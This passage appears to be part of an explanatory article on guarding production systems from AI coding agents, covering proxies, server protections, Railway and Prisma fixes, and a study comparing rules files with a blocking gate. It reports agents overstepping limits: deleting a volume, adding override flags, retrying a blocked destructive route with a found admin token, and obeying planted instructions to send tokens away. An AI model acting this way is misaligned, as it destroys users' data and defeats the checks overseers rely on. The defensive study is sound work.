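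The test used simulated versions of Jira, which tracks issues, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. A run failed if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the guard reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. The agents also fulfilled fewer tasks with the guard, 60.9% compared with 79.1%, though many of the tasks they fulfilled without it had exposed protected data. The guard raised the completion rate for useful work done without a violation by an estimated 21.8 percentage points.

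Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which has its own production version of the system. They also say the test did not cover production write controls or lasting human approvals. The results are good evidence that a proxy can keep protected data from an agent, but much weaker evidence about deployments or deletions.

Joos and Pradel's guard uses a language model to decide the cases its rules don't cover. The model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's explanation and the operation itself, and judges whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it. In tests that combined 340 attacks with ordinary bug-fixing tasks, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded without the guard and 10.59% with it. On 85 tasks without attacks, the agent solved about as many with the guard (72.94%) as without it (71.47%), but took an average of 47 seconds longer per task.

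That is a strong result against hidden malicious code, such as a test suite that sends a file to an attacker. But the guard also controls files and programs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of its proxy. The attacks also don't resemble an agent that deletes the wrong database through an approved service while trying to help.

### Protections on the server

The server has information that guards elsewhere can only infer, such as whether a volume serves production and which branch a team releases from. Its protections apply to every client, but none covers every case.

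| Protection | What the server does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protected branch | Refuses force pushes, deletions or unreviewed changes on chosen branches | An administrator's account may be able to remove the protection |
| Pre-receive hook | Runs the team's own script on each push and refuses the push if the script fails | The script covers only what its author thought of |
| Deletion protection | Refuses to delete a resource until someone switches the protection off | The data inside the resource |
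| Staged changes | Collects changes and applies them after a review | Requests that take another route |
| Approval by a second identity | Holds a change until another account approves it | An agent that can use both accounts |
| Soft delete | Hides deleted data but keeps it for a set time | A deletion that nobody notices in time |

A pre-receive hook gets the old commit, the new commit and the branch name before the server updates the branch. Git's local pre-push hook gets the same information, but the agent can't skip the server's hook with `--no-verify`. The server also has the branch's history, so the hook can recognize a force push. GitHub's public site doesn't run customers' pre-receive hooks, though its branch rules cover the common cases.

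Deletion protection on an Amazon database makes the server refuse to delete it until someone changes a setting. An agent that gets this refusal may well go on to change the setting, just as agents add the override flags they find in Prisma's error messages. Only an account the agent can't use should therefore have permission to change it. Even then, a command that drops every table will still work, because the protection only prevents deletion of the database as a whole.

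When a change needs approval from a second identity, who can approve it depends on which account the agent uses. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If an agent opens one from its developer's account, the developer can't approve it and a colleague has to. If the agent has its own account, the developer can approve the pull request, provided the agent can't also use the developer's login to approve its own work.

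### What Railway changed after April 2026

Railway had been adding protections one route at a time. On 3 April, three weeks before PocketOS lost its volume, Railway (2026) announced that deleting a project with its command-line tool would start a 48-hour grace period.

Railway acknowledges in *Changelog #0288* that volume deletions through the API got the same period only because of the incident. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of a volume's backups too. Delaying deletion is a better fix than any local rule against `volumeDelete` because it also protects customers who don't know about the problem.

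Abdelwahab goes too far, though, when he says the issue can't happen again. An agent with the database's password can still drop its tables through SQL, which doesn't go through Railway's API. He also says an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's MCP server, because the server offers only a fixed set of tools, but the agent can still use one of those tools on the wrong project. When Abdelwahab wrote, Railway's workspace-wide "Guardrails" didn't address deletion, since their only two policies restricted how members could expose services to the public internet.

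Railway's *Changelog #0303* (August 2026) describes a new way to restore a storage bucket that is waiting for deletion. Buckets already had a waiting period, but customers couldn't cancel the deletion from the dashboard, so the delay gave them little protection. The same release changed the editor for templates, which are reusable descriptions of a set of services. The editor now stages edits for review instead of saving them directly, and it lets the author return to an earlier version. Railway's own agent has to use the same process.

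Railway had also promised to review how customers choose a token's access. The August documentation explains the choices clearly, but Railway still did not offer read-only API tokens.

### Prisma's check runs in the client

Prisma added a guard against AI agents wiping databases in version 6.15.0 of its database tools, released on 27 August 2025. According to Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, the command-line tool checks its environment for signs of an AI agent. If it finds one, it won't run `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the database, until the user explicitly confirms. The announcement lists Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit among the agents the tool recognizes.

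This check runs on the developer's machine, in the program that sends the commands. The database receives no information that an agent is involved. If the agent uses `psql`, an older version of Prisma or a short script with the same password, the check doesn't run. It may also miss an agent that Prisma doesn't recognize. The announcement doesn't mention `prisma migrate diff`, the command that wiped the database in July 2026.

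The check is still useful because an agent trying to fix a migration is quite likely to use Prisma's own commands. Madden, writing for Prisma, admits that no tool can stop a process that has the database credentials from opening its own connection.

In July 2026 Prisma described the Migration Runner, a planned service for databases that Prisma hosts, as coming soon. The agent would request a migration through Prisma's API, and the service would run it with a credential the agent never receives. The service could first try the migration on a copy of the production database, and would back up the real one before changing it. Prisma 8 already labels each step of a migration as additive, widening, data or destructive, so a team could require approval for the destructive steps.

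### A rules file compared with a gate

The accepted answer to dimau's question about protecting a production system from an agent also recommended written instructions telling the agent to ask first. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested how such instructions compare with a gate, which is a filter that blocks forbidden requests.

The gate stood between the agent and a simulated service. It compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden routes, without using a language model, and returned an error for those on the list. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts and ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model) on small projects designed to tempt them. In some projects, the approved route refused the request, while an old route marked "do not use" would have worked. Others included a powerful token and a destructive administrator's command, or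 a planted instruction to send the agent's token to another address.

In 5 of 90 steps with the gate, an agent attempted a forbidden action. The agent was OpenCode each time, and the gate blocked all 11 requests involved. Three of those steps had no rules file, and the other two had one that forbade the action. In one step, OpenCode sent seven requests to a destructive route with different methods, and one request carried an administrator's token it had found in a backup file.

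Without the gate, a forbidden request reached the simulated service in 7 of 45 runs. The service itself refused the requests in 3 of those runs. In the other 4, one agent used the old route and three posted to the planted address. Two of those three included the token.

The gate's perfect record is unsurprising, since Dhuri wrote its list to match the boundaries in the test. The more useful findings are that agents seldom attempted a forbidden action and that a written rule didn't always stop them. The rules may have had some effect. In all five runs of the destructive task without the rules file, OpenCode used a token it had found. With the file, it tried this in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked it.

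In a separate set of coding tasks, the rules file lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. One line in the file asked for a safeguard against repeated requests, and Codex CLI added it where the task hadn't called for it. The other agents' scores hardly changed.

Dhuri worked alone, scored every result himself and ran each combination of agent, project and file once. With 15 runs per group at each boundary, the differences could easily be due to chance. The most serious limit comes from an error in his script, which ran the groups with and without the rules file only when the gate was in place. He had planned to run them without the gate too, but all 45 runs without it had a neutral file instead. The study therefore can't show whether a rules file prevents harm when there is no gate, or how much of the gap between 5 in 90 and 7 in 45 is due to the gate.

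The study also accidentally showed how easily agents can end up with access to keys. Dhuri's test program left four companies' API keys in every agent's environment, and one run printed all four. No agent used another company's key.

### Approvals and the user's request

Approvals slow work down, and people who get too many requests stop reading them. The server can require fewer approvals than a harness does. An agent may run fifty commands to prepare a release, but the server needs to hold only the final change to production, and it can show the reviewer the whole change at once. It can let recoverable writes through and hold only lasting writes and access changes. The agent can do other work while a change awaits approval. A team that releases twenty times a day may still find this too slow, and might rely instead on automatic tests and a quick way to restore the previous version.

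An approval should cover one exact request. Millstone and colleagues require it to cover every part of the held request that matters to the policy, so that an agent can't get approval for one change and then send another. The server should also check again before it acts, because the system may have changed while the request was waiting.

The server doesn't have the user's instructions, which is a harder problem. It can check whether the agent's account is allowed to delete a preview database, but not whether the user meant a different one. A credential made for one task provides some of this information, since it can name the project and the operation. A model at the proxy can compare the agent's request with the user's message, as in Joos and Pradel's system, though it can misjudge vague instructions, as auto mode's classifier can. If a person has to approve the change, the harness should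 attach the user's own words, because the agent's summary may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the request.

### One deployment, checked in three places

Suppose a developer asks an agent to release commit `b72e0d1` of a project called `shop` to the live site. The agent runs `./release.sh`, and the script sends this request to an invented hosting service:

```
POST /projects/shop/deployments
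Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer PLACEHOLDER

{"environment": "production", "commit": "b72e0d1"}
```

**The credential.** When the task began, the company's login system issued a one-hour token to the agent's own account. The token can create deployments in `shop`, but it can't approve them, delete disks or change the project's protections. The proxy holds the token, and the script has only the placeholder.

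The sandbox allows connections only to the proxy. The proxy decrypts the request, recognizes a deployment from the method and path, and reads the environment and commit from the body. The team's policy permits deployments of `shop`, so the proxy inserts the token and forwards the request. It attaches the developer's original message for the reviewer.

On the server, the hosting service checks the token and confirms that the commit is on the `main` branch and has passed its tests. Because the target is production, the service stores the deployment as pending. A colleague reads the developer's message and the list of changes, then approves that commit. The service releases it and keeps the previous version ready.

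The next table shows where this arrangement would catch some likely mistakes.

| Mistake | Where it stops |
|---|---|
| The script also tries to delete a disk | At the proxy, which has no rule permitting it; the token wouldn't allow it either |
| The script uses an old account token from a settings file | At the proxy, if it rejects any credential other than its placeholder |
| The commit hasn't passed its tests | At the server |
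| The agent tries to approve its own deployment | At the proxy or the server, since neither the policy nor the token permits approvals |
| The developer had said "the test site" | With the colleague, if they compare the message with the target |
| The release includes a migration that drops a column still in use | With the colleague, if the list of changes shows it |

The last two mistakes pass every automatic check, because the agent has permission to release `shop` to production and the request is valid. If the colleague doesn't notice the wrong target, the team can restore the previous version in minutes. Restoring the code won't recover the data from a dropped column, so the server should make a backup before it runs the migration.
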